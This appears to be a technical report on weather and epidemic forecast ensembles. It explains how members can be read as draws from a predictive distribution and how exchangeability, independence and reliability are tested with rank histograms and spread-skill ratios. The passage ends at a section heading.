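# Forecast Ensembles as Samples from a Predictive Distribution, and Their Reduction to Summary Forecasts

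## Forms a forecast can take, from one number to a full distribution

A forecast is a statement about a quantity not yet known, such as tomorrow's highest temperature or the flow of a river over the next three days. Forecasters can show their uncertainty by issuing probabilities along with a best guess. The most complete way to do so is a *predictive distribution*, the probabilities a forecaster assigns to all possible outcomes given what they know at the time. Weather services, epidemiologists, climate scientists and developers of machine-learned forecasting models seldom write this distribution as a formula. Many instead issue an *ensemble*, a set of complete possible futures called *members*, often made by running one computer model many times with different starting conditions or random numbers. Under certain conditions, a reader can treat the members as random draws from the predictive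 distribution. The ensemble then approximates the full distribution, and anyone can compute averages, quantiles and intervals from it.

A predictive distribution depends on what the forecaster knows, so two forecasters with different observations of the same river will have different distributions for it, even if neither is mistaken. Talagrand, in *On some aspects of ensemble prediction*, describes the uncertainty of a weather forecast as the probability distribution of the future state of the flow, conditional on all the relevant information available, and says ensemble forecasting must aim to produce a sample of that distribution. Uncertainty in both the starting state and the model's dynamics shapes the distribution.

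### One quantity at one date

For a single quantity, such as the flow Y on day 1, the *cumulative distribution function* F(x) gives the probability that Y is at most x. Its slope is the *density*, and the area under the density between two values is the probability that Y falls between them. Either function fully specifies the distribution of Y, so every simpler form can be calculated from it. The *quantile* at level q is the value below which Y falls with probability q, found by inverting F. Two quantiles bound an *interval*; for example, the central 90% interval runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile. A forecaster who issues one number usually picks the mean, which minimizes the expected squared error, or the median, which minimizes the expected absolute error.

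Organisers of forecasting projects have to decide which of these forms to accept. Hubverse is a set of shared data standards and software for "hubs" that collect forecasts, mostly of epidemics, from many modelling teams. Hubverse's *Model output* lists the forms a team may submit: mean, median, quantile, cumulative distribution function, probability mass function and sample. A probability mass function gives a probability to each of a list of categories, such as the weeks in which a season might peak. The documentation also gives an invented forecast of next week's disease rate, with a mean of 5 and quantiles of 2, 3 and 10 at the 25%, 50% and 75% levels. Under this forecast, the rate has a 50% chance of falling between 2 and 10. The mean is well above the median because the upper half of the distribution stretches much further than the lower half. We can't tell from these four numbers how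 far it stretches beyond 10.

### Several dates at once

Most decisions involve more than one date. A *trajectory* is one possible future, with a value for every date (and place) in the forecast. Suppose a forecaster has five equally likely trajectories for a river's flow, and the river floods at 50 cubic metres per second.

| Member | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 60 | 30 |
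| B | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 30 | 20 | 60 |
| D | 25 | 55 | 35 |
| E | 55 | 35 | 25 |

Every member reaches 50 on exactly one day. On this forecast the flood is certain, and its arrival day is not.

On day 1, the flow is at least 50 in two of the five members, B (60) and E (55), so the forecast probability of a flow that high is 40%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes the same rule for weather ensembles, which generally consist of five to 100 simulations. Each simulation counts as a sample from the distribution over future weather, and the forecast probability of an event is roughly the fraction of simulations in which it occurs.

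That calculation used only one column of the table. The day 1 column approximates the *marginal distribution* of the flow on day 1, meaning the distribution of the outcome at one date and place, taken alone. The *joint distribution* is the distribution over whole trajectories, so it includes how the values at different dates and places are related. The rows of the table approximate it. In rows B and E, a flood on day 1 is followed by a lower flow on day 2, and this relationship would be lost if each column were listed separately in no particular order.

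All the hubverse forms except the sample summarise one marginal distribution. Samples can also capture dependence, such as that between dates, depending on how they are labelled. In hubverse's *Sample output type*, each submitted value carries a label, and values that share a label belong to the same possible future. A model that simulates the dates in sequence can give its values for 7 and 14 days ahead the same label, but one that draws each date independently must use different labels because it has no valid way to pair them. The hub decides which values must be sampled jointly. If it requires the shares of four virus variants to be consistent with one another at each place and date, it will also accept samples that join the dates as well as the variants, but it will reject trajectories that follow each variant separately. So "100 samples" can mean 100 possible futures or 100 unconnected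 values for each date, and a histogram for any single date would look the same either way.

A forecast can have good marginal distributions but a poor joint one. Howard and Barnes (2026) found such a case in *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?* They trained a diffusion model, a neural network that generates samples by removing noise step by step, to forecast weekly sea level at eight tide gauges on the US East Coast. For each of 184 starting dates between 2022 and 2025, they drew 500 ensemble members at lead times of 2, 4, 8 and 12 weeks. For comparison, they drew 500 values from past sea levels at the same time of year.

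At single stations, the model beat the historical draws at all four lead times on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a whole marginal distribution with the value that occurred. On the variogram score, which compares the forecast differences between pairs of stations with the observed differences, the model did worse than the historical draws at every lead time. The worst pair was Atlantic City and the Battery in New York, whose sea levels have a correlation of 0.98. Errors in the spread at single stations also affect the variogram score, so it is not a clean measure of dependence. Still, the model's skill at each station did not carry over to the stations taken together.

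More training data may not cure this. Howard and Barnes repeated the exercise on a simplified 40-variable model of the atmosphere, with training sets equivalent to up to about 170 years. The gap between the two kinds of skill remained at forecast ranges of 5 and 10 days. An ensemble they made by running the true equations from slightly different starting states had a much smaller gap.

### Two meanings of "ensemble"

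Meteorologists use "ensemble" for a set of trajectories that belong to one forecast, while epidemiologists and machine-learning researchers often use it for a single forecast made by merging the forecasts of several models. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) uses both meanings. It studies time-series foundation models, which are neural networks trained on many series so that they can forecast a new one without retraining. It calls a set of sampled futures from one model a "trajectory ensemble" and the merging of several models "ensembling". The rest of this report uses "ensemble" only in the meteorologists' sense and calls the merging of models *multi-model combination*.

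The two overlap in practice, which is one reason people confuse them. Pooling the members of three models produces a multi-model combination that is still a set of trajectories, whereas averaging the models' quantiles produces a combination with no members. Perez-Diaz and colleagues point out that if one model supplies trajectories and another only quantiles, whoever combines them must first convert them to a common form, which can mean discarding information from the richer forecast.

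### What one can compute from what

Perez-Diaz and colleagues rank four forms of forecast by what a user can get from them. Trajectories rank highest. Next are what the study calls parametric forecasts, which give a distribution from a named family, such as the normal, for each date separately. Quantiles for each date rank third, and point forecasts, which give one number per date, rank last.

A richer forecast can be reduced to a simpler one with arithmetic alone. Given a set of trajectories, the share of members at or below each value on a given date estimates the cumulative distribution for that date. Sorting the members' values for that date gives quantiles, and averaging them gives the mean. As the number of members grows, the largest gap between the estimated and true marginal cumulative distribution functions shrinks to zero (the Glivenko–Cantelli theorem). This holds if the members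 are independent draws from the true distribution, which is a strong assumption.

Turning a few quantiles into a full distribution requires assuming a family of distributions, which the quantiles don't specify. For a normal distribution, two quantiles are enough, because the distance between them fixes the standard deviation. The quartiles in hubverse's made-up forecast are 2 and 10, so the fitted normal has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 8 divided by 1.35, about 5.9. But its median is also 6, while the forecast's is 3, and it gives a 16% chance of a negative disease rate. A skewed family would fit better, but whoever does the fitting has to choose which one, and so how long the tail above 10 is.

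Turning separate distributions for each date into trajectories is harder because it requires a *copula*, the part of a joint distribution that describes dependence. Infinitely many copulas are compatible with the same marginal distributions, so the user has to take one from historical data or another ensemble. A user who starts from point forecasts needs a record of past errors. One common method, split conformal prediction, measures the errors on data set aside and puts a band around each new forecast wide enough to have covered, say, 95% of those errors. The resulting interval has the right coverage, but it does not give the probability of a particular event, such as a flow above 50.

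The ordering reflects what a user can compute from each form of forecast, and a poor set of trajectories will give poor answers to every question. A form higher in the order is also not always the better choice. About two-thirds of the foundation models in the survey by Perez-Diaz and colleagues produce only point or parametric forecasts, and some developers have deliberately switched to a lower form. Chronos, a model from Amazon researchers, issued trajectories. Its successors ChronosBolt and Chronos-2 issue quantiles, and their developers reported better accuracy and much faster forecasts. This is an improvement for a user who only needs an interval for each date. A user who needs to know how long a river will stay above 50 must add a model of the dependence between dates, and cannot recover the original model's dependence if only the quantiles were kept.

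### What a density has that an ensemble lacks

The joint density over whole trajectories ranks above all four of these forms. Anyone who had it could draw as many members as they liked. Even a marginal density, which ranks below trajectories, contains information that a finite ensemble lacks. The argument that trajectories determine every form below them relies on the number of members growing without limit, but forecasters stop at 50, or at five.

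In the river example, if the five members were the whole distribution, the flow on day 1 could be 30 or 55 but not 40, and it could not exceed 60 on any day. Neither is plausible. A density is smooth, so it spreads probability over the values between the members and beyond the largest one. It also gives each event an exact probability, the area under a curve. Counting members can only give multiples of one fifth, and another five runs of the same model might well give a different multiple.

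This matters most in the tails, where a fitted density is also least reliable because its shape had to be chosen. A normal curve fitted to a heavy-tailed quantity, for example, makes extreme values look rarer than they are. Using the ensemble directly avoids that choice, but estimating extreme quantiles stably then takes many members. With a finite number of members, it seems fair to treat the ordering as partial, because the ensemble contains the dependence between dates, while a fitted marginal density provides a continuous shape and an estimate of the extremes, which may be inaccurate.

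### Epstein, Leith and the origin of the ensemble

Meteorologists first tried to work with the distribution itself. In the 1960s Edward Lorenz showed that even the smallest error in the starting state of the atmosphere grows until, after about two weeks, a forecast has lost all skill. Epstein (1969), *Stochastic dynamic prediction*, treated the laws of the atmosphere as deterministic and the starting state as uncertain. The probability density φ over the model's possible states X then obeys a continuity equation, ∂φ/∂t + ∇·(φ dX/dt) = 0, where dX/dt is the rate of change that the model prescribes at each state. The density of a fluid that flows without gain or loss obeys the same equation. The lecture notes of Kalnay (2006), *Ensemble forecasting*, quote the idea as "no member of the ensemble may be created or destroyed".

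The equation cannot be solved in practice for a weather model. It is linear in the density, but Palmer (2018) explains in *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System*, a history of ensembles at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, that it is in effect infinite-dimensional and that cutting it down to a few dimensions does not give a reliable approximation. Epstein knew that only approximate solutions were practical and proposed forecasting just the means, variances and covariances of the model's variables, with an added assumption to eliminate the higher-order terms. To test this method on a three-variable model of Lorenz's, Epstein ran the model 500 times from different starting points and treated the result as the true distribution. The method agreed well with that distribution for several simulated days.

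Epstein's method took too much computation for large models. By Kalnay's count, a model with N variables needs N(N+1)/2 + N equations under this method, which is as much work as about (N+3)/2 ordinary forecasts. That is three forecasts for a model with three variables and about half a million for a model with a million.

In 1974 Cecil Leith proposed pursuing the same aim by running the ordinary model a modest number of times from randomly perturbed starting states. Epstein had used 500 runs as a check, whereas Leith proposed using far fewer as the forecast itself. Kalnay explains why a small number might be enough. At long range, a single forecast has twice the error variance of a forecast of the climatological average. The mean of m forecasts has 1 + 1/m times that variance, so with eight members it exceeds the climatological forecast's error variance by only an eighth. Leith tested the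 idea on an analytical model of turbulence and concluded that as few as eight members gave an adequate best estimate, though estimating the size of the forecast's error might take more.

The method needs only m runs and a rule for the perturbations. Ideally the perturbations have the same covariance as the errors in the analysis, the forecaster's estimate of the present state of the atmosphere. Forecasters can estimate those errors only approximately, so the resemblance between the runs and draws from the predictive distribution has depended on an estimate from the start.

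## Reading ensemble members as draws from a distribution

Leith replaced an equation for the density with a handful of model runs. To get a probability from those runs, a user has to treat them as a random sample. Statisticians call this the *Monte Carlo* reading of an ensemble, after the practice of estimating a quantity by random sampling. The members X₁, …, X_K are treated as independent draws from one distribution, F_θ, where θ stands for the observations, the model and the rules for perturbing it, which together fix the forecast on a given day. The fraction of members in which an event occurs then estimates its probability under F_θ. If 10 of 50 members have frost on Tuesday, the estimate is 20%, with a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 50), or about 6 percentage points.

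Bröcker and Kantz (2011), in *The concept of exchangeability in ensemble forecasting*, point out that F_θ is often only a mental construct. Users see the members and have to infer F_θ from them. In December 2026 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) described an experimental neural network that forecasts up to six weeks ahead. According to ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), 45 members predicted a sudden warming of the stratosphere on 10 November, 17 days in advance. Dividing 45 by the number of members run gives the share that predicted the warming, but treating that share as a probability requires further assumptions.

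### Exchangeable, independent, reliable

People who treat members as draws usually make three claims at once:

- **Exchangeability.** The joint distribution of the members stays the same however someone reorders them, so the label "member 7" carries no information.
- **Independence.** Given θ, the members are separate draws from a single F_θ. Anyone who knew F_θ would learn nothing about one member from another.
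- **Reliability.** Given θ, the outcome X₀ also has the distribution F_θ and is independent of the members. It behaves like one more member.

Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable members can be dependent. Neither property makes an ensemble reliable. For example, a computer can draw 50 temperatures for tomorrow independently from a normal distribution with a mean of 12°C and a standard deviation of 1°C. If the true temperature typically differs from 12°C by 3°C, the ensemble is unreliable even though its members are independent and exchangeable.

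*A Bayesian framework for verification and recalibration of ensemble forecasts* (Siegert, Stephenson and colleagues, 2018) reports a gap of this kind in UK Met Office forecasts of the winter North Atlantic Oscillation, a pressure pattern that affects European winters, for 1992 to 2011. Its statistical model writes the outcome in year t as μ_y + s_t + ε_t and member r as μ_x + βs_t + η_t,r. The signal s_t is the predictable part that the forecasts and the outcome share, and ε and η are noise. The model treats the members as exchangeable. The outcome is exchangeable with them only if the means μ_y and μ_x are equal, β is 1 and the two noise terms have the same variance.

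Siegert and colleagues concluded with over 99% certainty that the signal was weaker, relative to the noise, in the members than in the real winters, so they advised against treating the raw members as representative scenarios. The 95% interval for the correlation between the ensemble mean and the outcome ran from 0.19 to 0.68, so the forecasts still had skill even if the members were not draws from the right distribution.

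Fifty values picked at random from past Januaries are exchangeable and independent, and in a stable climate they are also reliable, but they contain no information specific to this January. These three properties concern whether a user can trust the forecast probabilities, and a trustworthy forecast may still be vague.

Exchangeability among the members alone is a weak claim, because a forecaster can always achieve it by randomly shuffling the members' labels, even if 49 are good and one is absurd. Shuffling does not make the outcome exchangeable with the members, which is the property that matters to a user.

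### Why independence is too narrow

Suppose a forecaster issues a temperature ensemble every day for a year. The centre of the ensemble moves with the seasons and has a standard deviation of 3°C over the year. Each day, the members scatter around it independently with a standard deviation of 1°C. Over the year, any two members have a correlation of 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9, because both are high in July and low in January. On any single day, however, their deviations from the centre are independent.

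Bröcker and Kantz put this in general form. For a group of forecasts, the joint probability that X₁ < x₁, …, X_K < x_K is the average of the product F_θ(x₁) × … × F_θ(x_K) over the values of θ in the group. An average of products is not in general a product, so the members are no longer independent. They remain exchangeable, because reordering the x's does not change the average. The members are independent only conditional on the full state θ, and people checking forecasts cannot condition on it because they need many cases, each with its own θ.

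A user with a single forecast is in a similar position. The user doesn't know F_θ, and after seeing frost in 40 members will expect it in the 41st. The members are therefore dependent for this user, which is why looking at them is useful.

Bröcker and Kantz's other argument concerns forecasts of many variables at once. Some tests of these forecasts reduce each member to a single number computed from all the other members, such as the length of the shortest network of lines connecting them. These numbers are strongly dependent because any two share almost all their inputs, but they are exchangeable if the original members are.

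If ties have probability zero, the probabilities of the members' ranks are the same whether the members are independent draws from one distribution or only exchangeable. Exchangeability makes all K! orderings of K members equally likely. A given member holds a given position in (K − 1)! of these orderings, so it holds that position with probability 1/K. If the outcome is exchangeable with the members, it likewise takes each of the K + 1 possible positions with probability 1/(K + 1). The rank histogram, which counts these positions over many forecasts, is based on this result.

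The share of members with frost also remains an unbiased estimate when members are exchangeable but correlated. If frost in any two members has correlation ρ, the variance of the share is [p(1 − p)/K][1 + (K − 1)ρ]. With 50 members and ρ = 0.1, perhaps because all of them share one random error in the starting state, the standard error in the example above rises from 6 points to 14, and it would stay above 12 with any number of members. If the members were independent, the standard error would keep shrinking toward zero as the ensemble grew.

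De Finetti's theorem says that the variables in an infinite exchangeable sequence are independent given some random quantity θ. Bröcker and Kantz use an urn to show that this need not hold for a finite exchangeable ensemble, even a large one. The urn holds N balls, a random proportion θ of them red and the rest blue. Draws without replacement are exchangeable but not independent given θ, because the first N − 1 balls determine the colour of the last. They are nearly independent given θ only when the draws are few compared with the balls left in the urn.

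Bröcker and Kantz left open what this means for the ways forecasters generate members. Forecasters can check whether the same procedure could add one more member without changing the existing ones. If it could, it is reasonable to treat the members as independent given what they have in common. If the procedure fixes the members jointly, they are more like balls drawn without replacement from a small urn.

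### Perturbed starting conditions

The systems in this table serve as examples for the rest of the section. All but Sonny-ENS were operational in 2026.

| System | Run by | Members | What makes the members differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENS | ECMWF | 50 and a control | Starting states and random physics in a physics-based model |
| AIFS ENS v2 | ECMWF | 50 and a control | Random noise in a neural network |
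| AIGEFS | NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency | 31 | A neural network started from NOAA's physics-based ensemble, GEFS |
| HGEFS | NOAA | 62 | Pools AIGEFS with the 31 members of GEFS |
| WeatherNext 3 | Google | 64 | Random noise, dropout and two trained copies of a network |
| Sonny-ENS | Research model | 51 | Dropout and three trained copies of a network |

ECMWF makes its analysis by fitting its model to observations. To represent the uncertainty in the analysis, it repeats the fit 50 times, each time adding random noise to the observations in proportion to their estimated errors. It also perturbs the model's physics, soil moisture, sea-surface temperature and sea ice, as described in its *Ensemble of Data Assimilations (EDA)*. Since each fit has its own noise, the 50 perturbed analyses are close to independent draws. ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026) explains that they would be a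 reliable sample if they represented every source of error accurately, but that experiments indicate they do not yet.

Until 2019 ECMWF had only 25 perturbed analyses for 50 members, so it used each perturbation twice, once with its sign reversed. In *A 50-member Ensemble of Data Assimilations*, Lang, Hólm and colleagues compared pairs of members over 41 days. Under the old scheme, the difference between the two members of a plus–minus pair was distinctly unlike the difference between two unrelated members. With one perturbation per member, this discrepancy disappeared.

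The pairing of members in the old ensemble mattered most to researchers, who test model changes on small ensembles to save computing time. Leutbecher explains in ECMWF's newsletter that tests with fewer than ten members can predict the performance of a large ensemble if the members are exchangeable and the researchers use a fair score, which is adjusted for ensemble size. The first eight members of the old ensemble were four mirrored pairs, so they did not behave like eight members picked at random from the 50.

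The members of the new scheme aren't fully independent either. ECMWF's *Improving mesoscale aspects in the ensemble forecast initial conditions* notes that the perturbed analyses come from a configuration that needs less computation. Forecasters shift the whole set so that its mean matches the more accurate unperturbed analysis. On large scales, member k starts from c + (e_k − ē), where c is the unperturbed analysis, e_k is the perturbed analysis and ē is the mean of all 50. The 50 deviations sum to zero, so any 49 of them determine the last, as in the urn, and a 51st member would change all the others. The deviations are still exchangeable, and the correlation between any two is −1/49, which is far too small to matter to a user. Since May 2026 ECMWF has taken the small scales directly from the perturbed analyses, with no shift.

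### The control run

ECMWF also runs one forecast, the control, from the unperturbed analysis with unperturbed physics. *Medium Range Ensemble*, an ECMWF user guide, tells users to treat the control as an "equally valid member", but also notes that each perturbed member has lower skill than the control when averaged over many forecasts. If so, the control is not exchangeable with the perturbed members.

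The control differs from the perturbed members because it starts at the centre of the distribution. Suppose the unperturbed analysis has an error variance of σ², and the perturbations have the same variance and are independent of the analysis error and of one another. The control then starts at a mean squared distance of σ² from both the truth and each perturbed member. Each perturbed member starts at a mean squared distance of 2σ² from both the truth and every other perturbed member. The truth is therefore as far from the perturbed members as they are from one another, as expected of another draw from the same distribution.

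A user who counts all 51 members includes the control run, which is usually too central, but at a weight of 1 in 51 it has little effect. The control should also differ less from the other members as lead time increases, because small differences in the starting state grow until the control is as far from the truth as any other run.

### Members chosen to grow fastest

ECMWF's model has about a billion variables, and 50 random perturbations can easily miss the few directions in which errors grow quickly. The members would then stay close together even when the forecast was uncertain. To avoid this, ECMWF adds perturbations built from *singular vectors*, the changes to the starting state that grow most over the next 48 hours in a linearised version of the model. It uses the leading 50 for each hemisphere outside the tropics, plus a few for regions with tropical cyclones.

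If each member were simply one of these vectors, the ensemble would be a list of worst cases. Instead, ECMWF gives every member its own random combination of them, with normally distributed weights, and it can make as many members as it likes this way. That supports exchangeability and independence. (One passage in the documentation still describes random weights for odd-numbered members only, which looks like a leftover from the plus–minus scheme.)

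The distribution from which ECMWF draws its singular-vector perturbations is questionable because it covers only the fast-growing directions, whereas real analysis errors can lie in any direction. ECMWF also sets the size of the perturbations empirically to give the ensemble adequate spread. A draw from this distribution represents the error poorly at the start of the forecast and better from about day 2, when the fast-growing errors dominate. ECMWF cites some support from a simplified model of the atmosphere, in which small spread in a small singular-vector ensemble reliably indicated small spread in a much larger ensemble with random perturbations. A rival method of choosing perturbations did less well.

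### Random terms in the physics

Two runs from the same starting state will also diverge if the model contains random terms. Weather models approximate processes too small for their grid, such as convection and cloud formation, and ECMWF randomly varies 27 uncertain elements of those approximations. Each element has its own probability distribution and random field, which changes over distances of 1,000 and 3,000 km and over periods of 3 and 30 days. Each member gets a new set of fields, so drawing more random numbers is enough to define another member.

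ECMWF chooses the widths of those distributions and revises them. *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1* describes how ECMWF narrowed the random range for surface friction after signs that some members had excessive winds near the surface. The change reduced the spread of wind speeds, especially over oceans, and the ensemble stayed reliable. F_θ is therefore partly a product of tuning against past outcomes, and the case for treating it as the right distribution depends on that tuning.

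### Noise, dropout and copies of a network

Independence is easiest to achieve in machine-learned ensembles. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google model that feeds a short vector of random numbers into the network's internal layers, with a different vector for each member. ECMWF's AIFS ENS takes a related approach. According to ECMWF, version 2 starts from the control run's analysis, so the network has to represent the uncertainty that the physics-based ensemble introduces through its starting states.

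Rasp and colleagues trained WeatherNext 3 to learn the distribution from data by minimizing the CRPS separately for each variable, place and time step. This objective does not directly reward the right dependence between places and dates, which the model of Howard and Barnes did not capture well.

*Dropout* randomly switches off part of a network's internal signals, so that each member comes from a slightly different network. *Sonny-ENS* (Cheon, 2026) uses it as the only source of randomness in each network, with new random choices for every member at every 12-hour step. Earlier neural-network ensembles that used dropout or several trained copies had too little spread. Cheon trained the networks on the CRPS with dropout switched on, and the spread matched the error of the ensemble mean almost exactly in two test years.

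Cheon found that dropout injected most of its variation in the tropics, but that the spread then grew mainly in the mid-latitude storm tracks. The pattern of growth correlated at 0.91 with a standard measure of how fast storms amplify there. The dynamics the network had learned shaped much of the distribution, so the arbitrary noise could produce realistic uncertainty without resembling real analysis errors.

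WeatherNext 3 uses dropout to correct a different problem, too little spread among members. A network learns how much spread it needs from its errors on the training data, which are smaller than its errors on new weather. During training, Rasp and colleagues give all members the same dropout pattern at each step, so the network can't use dropout as a source of spread. In real forecasts each member gets its own pattern, which adds the missing spread.

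Training several copies of a network from different random starting points breaks exchangeability slightly. Sonny-ENS takes 17 members from each of three copies, and two members from the same copy share that copy's errors. Once the networks are trained, the members are independent draws from three distributions, one for each copy. If the copies give frost probabilities of 10%, 20% and 30%, the share of all 51 members that predict frost estimates the average, 20%. Averaging probabilities this way is called a linear pool. The departure from exchangeability seems small, since Cheon found that using one copy instead of three worsened the CRPS by only 0.8%.

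### Lagged starts and pooled models

Forecasters can also enlarge an ensemble by adding members from earlier runs. WeatherNext 3 issues 64 members every hour, so a user could pool the last six runs into 384 members. Members of the same run are exchangeable, but those from older runs are draws from a distribution based on older observations. Rasp and colleagues found that hourly updates improved skill at short lead times, particularly for fast-changing variables like rain, so pooling would do the most harm there. Starting a few hours earlier should make little difference to a forecast ten days ahead.

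The same difficulty is greater when members come from different models. Ben Bouallégue, Ferro and colleagues, in *Predictive verification for the design of partially exchangeable multi-model ensembles*, call such sets partially exchangeable, because swapping two members of the same model leaves their joint distribution unchanged, but swapping members of different models does not. For example, Courbariaux, Barbillon and colleagues (2019), in *Post-processing multi-ensemble temperature and precipitation forecasts through an Exchangeable Gamma Normal model*, note that the odd- and even-numbered members of the Canadian weather service's ensemble come from different models. They propose checking whether each member takes every rank about equally often, and splitting the ensemble into exchangeable groups if not.

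NOAA's HGEFS deliberately pools 31 members from the physics-based GEFS with 31 from the neural network AIGEFS. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reported that it became operational in December 2025. The two sets of members are not independent samples, because AIGEFS starts from GEFS, according to NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification*. Together they resemble a sample from an equal mixture of the two models' distributions.

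Probability theory doesn't imply that this mixture is the right distribution, so the case for it is empirical. According to NOAA (2025), HGEFS outperformed both of the ensembles it combines across all major atmospheric fields, but its hurricane intensity forecasts were worse than those of GEFS alone. Climate scientists also pool models, but they can't yet check projections for distant decades against observations.

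ECMWF's cyclone products from AIFS ENS have 52 members: 50 perturbed members, the control, and the forecast of a separate deterministic network, AIFS Single. Cheon notes that deterministic networks trained to minimize squared error produce blurrier forecasts as the lead time grows. If AIFS Single shares that tendency, its storm is closer to an average of possible storms than to a draw from them.

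### Members with unequal weights

When members differ in quality, a forecaster can give them unequal weights. Courbariaux and colleagues describe a common method, Bayesian model averaging, which places a probability curve around each member and weights each curve by the estimated probability that its member is the best one. Exchangeable members must have equal weights because their labels carry no information. Unequal weights that persist over many forecasts are evidence that the members are not exchangeable.

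The probability of an event is then the total weight of the members in which it happens. In the river example, where B and E flood on day 1, equal weights gave 40%. If the weights are 0.4 for B, 0.3 for E and 0.1 for each of the other three, the probability is 70%.

Weights can also depend on a member's values. If the gauge reads 22 on day 1, a forecaster can give more weight to A and D, which had 20 and 25 that day, and less to B and E. This raises the forecast probability of a flood on day 2. The weighting is compatible with exchangeability because it treats any two members with the same values alike.

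The members of a weighted set aren't equally likely, so a user can't estimate probabilities just by counting them. The forecaster can produce a set of equally likely members by drawing at random from the old set, with each member's chance equal to its weight. Heavily weighted members will then appear several times, and the new set will contain fewer distinct futures. A standard measure of how many equally weighted members a weighted set is equivalent to is one divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 this is 3.6, so the five weighted members estimate an average about as well as three or four equally weighted ones.

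## Testing whether the outcome behaves like one more member

How forecasters generate ensemble members can justify treating them as exchangeable with one another. Reliability also requires the outcome to behave like one more member, and the evidence for that has to come from a record of past forecasts and their outcomes.

### Why one outcome is not enough

If 10 of 50 members predict frost on Tuesday and frost occurs, the forecast probability of 20% may still have been right, because frost should follow about one in five such forecasts. Talagrand notes that a probability distribution, unlike tomorrow's temperature, is no better known after the event than before it. A single outcome is informative only in extreme cases, such as a value far outside a narrow ensemble.

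Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, treat the outcome on each occasion t as one draw from a true distribution G_t, for which the forecaster issues a distribution F_t. An ideal forecaster issues F_t = G_t every time. Nobody observes G_t, so a test can use only the forecasts and the outcomes.

If a forecaster issued exactly the same distribution many times, a tester could compare it with the outcomes on those occasions, but forecasts rarely repeat often enough. Talagrand's example is a weekly forecast of which of four weather patterns will prevail over the North Atlantic in winter. Five members can split among the four patterns in 56 ways, but three winters include only about 60 forecasts. Rare events raise the same difficulty. For an event that happens about four times a year, Talagrand estimates that it takes about 10 years of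 daily forecasts to check a forecast probability of 1%, and 50 years to check one of 0.2%.

Practical tests therefore pool forecasts that differ from one another and check a property that every reliable ensemble must have.

### The rank histogram

If the outcome is exchangeable with the M members of an ensemble, all orderings of the M + 1 values are equally likely, so the outcome has probability 1/(M + 1) of falling in each position when the values are sorted. With four members at 3, 5, 6 and 9 degrees and an outcome of 7, the outcome ranks fourth of five. Over 500 independent four-member forecasts, an exchangeable outcome should fall in each position about 100 times, with a standard deviation of about 9.

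Anderson, Hamill and Colucci, and Talagrand's group independently proposed the rank histogram in 1996 and 1997. It charts how often the outcome takes each rank among the ensemble members. If the outcome behaves like one more member, every rank is equally likely. The histogram suits weather forecasts because this holds for any continuous distribution, even one that changes every day.

Departures from flatness have typical shapes. The table assumes a very large ensemble and an outcome that is normally distributed around each day's centre with a standard deviation of 1.

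| Distribution of the members | Outcomes in the members' lowest tenth | Outcomes in the members' highest tenth | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the outcome's | 10% | 10% | Flat |
| Centre too low by 1 | 1% | 39% | Slopes up to the right |
| Standard deviation 0.5 | 26% | 26% | U |
| Standard deviation 2 | 0.5% | 0.5% | Dome |

If the members are too cold, the outcome falls near the top of the ensemble too often. If they are too close together, it falls outside the ensemble too often, at either end, and if they are too far apart, it falls near the middle too often.

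Rain complicates the counting because many values are exactly zero. If the outcome and 30 of 50 members are dry, the outcome could take any position from 1 to 31. *RainAtlas* (2026), a dataset for models that add fine detail to coarse rainfall maps, warns that counting only the members strictly below the outcome puts every dry outcome in the first position. This gives the histogram a tall first bar, which makes the ensemble look as if it forecasts too much rain. Placing the outcome at random among the tied values removes this artefact. *Learning Probabilistic Filters with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) proves that the outcome's position is then uniform when the members are independent draws from the true distribution.

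A tester must also decide how much unevenness chance can explain. The usual tests of flatness, such as Pearson's chi-squared test, assume that the positions are independent from one forecast to the next, but positions at stations under the same weather system are not independent. *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (Hamill, 2001) advises using cases far enough apart in time and space to count as independent. *Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence* (Bröcker, 2018) develops tests that allow for correlation in time. These tests rely on a proof that, if the ensemble is reliable, the correlation between positions fades quickly as the forecasts get further apart in time.

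### Comparing spread with error

Another test compares how far apart the members are with how far their mean falls from the outcome. Suppose that on a given day the M members and the outcome are independent draws from a distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The members' mean varies around μ with variance σ²/M, and the outcome with variance σ², so the expected squared error of the mean is the sum, σ²(M + 1)/M. The variance of the members, calculated with M − 1 in the denominator, has an expected value of σ². Averaged over many days, the squared error of the mean should therefore be (M + 1)/M times the variance of the members.

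Exchangeability alone gives the same relation. Let v be the variance over the whole record of any one of the M + 1 values, and c the covariance between any two of them. Then

E[(Y − X̄)²] = v + [v + (M − 1)c]/M − 2c = (v − c)(M + 1)/M,

and the expected variance of the members around their mean is v − c. In the earlier example of a year of daily temperature forecasts, v was 10 and c was 9, so the members' variance on a single day was 1. The seasonal swing appears in both v and c and cancels.

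Forecasters usually report a *spread–skill ratio*. To compute it, they multiply the average member variance by (M + 1)/M, where M is the number of members, divide by the average squared error of the ensemble mean, and take the square root. A ratio below 1 suggests too little spread. Without the (M + 1)/M correction, a reliable ensemble would have a ratio of about 0.91 with five members and about 0.99 with 50.

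A constant bias distorts the comparison between the members' variance and the squared error of their mean. If the variance is 4 and the mean is always one degree too low, the squared error averages about 5, so the ensemble seems to have too little spread even if its spread is right. Testers can subtract the average error at each place before comparing the two.

### Reliability diagrams

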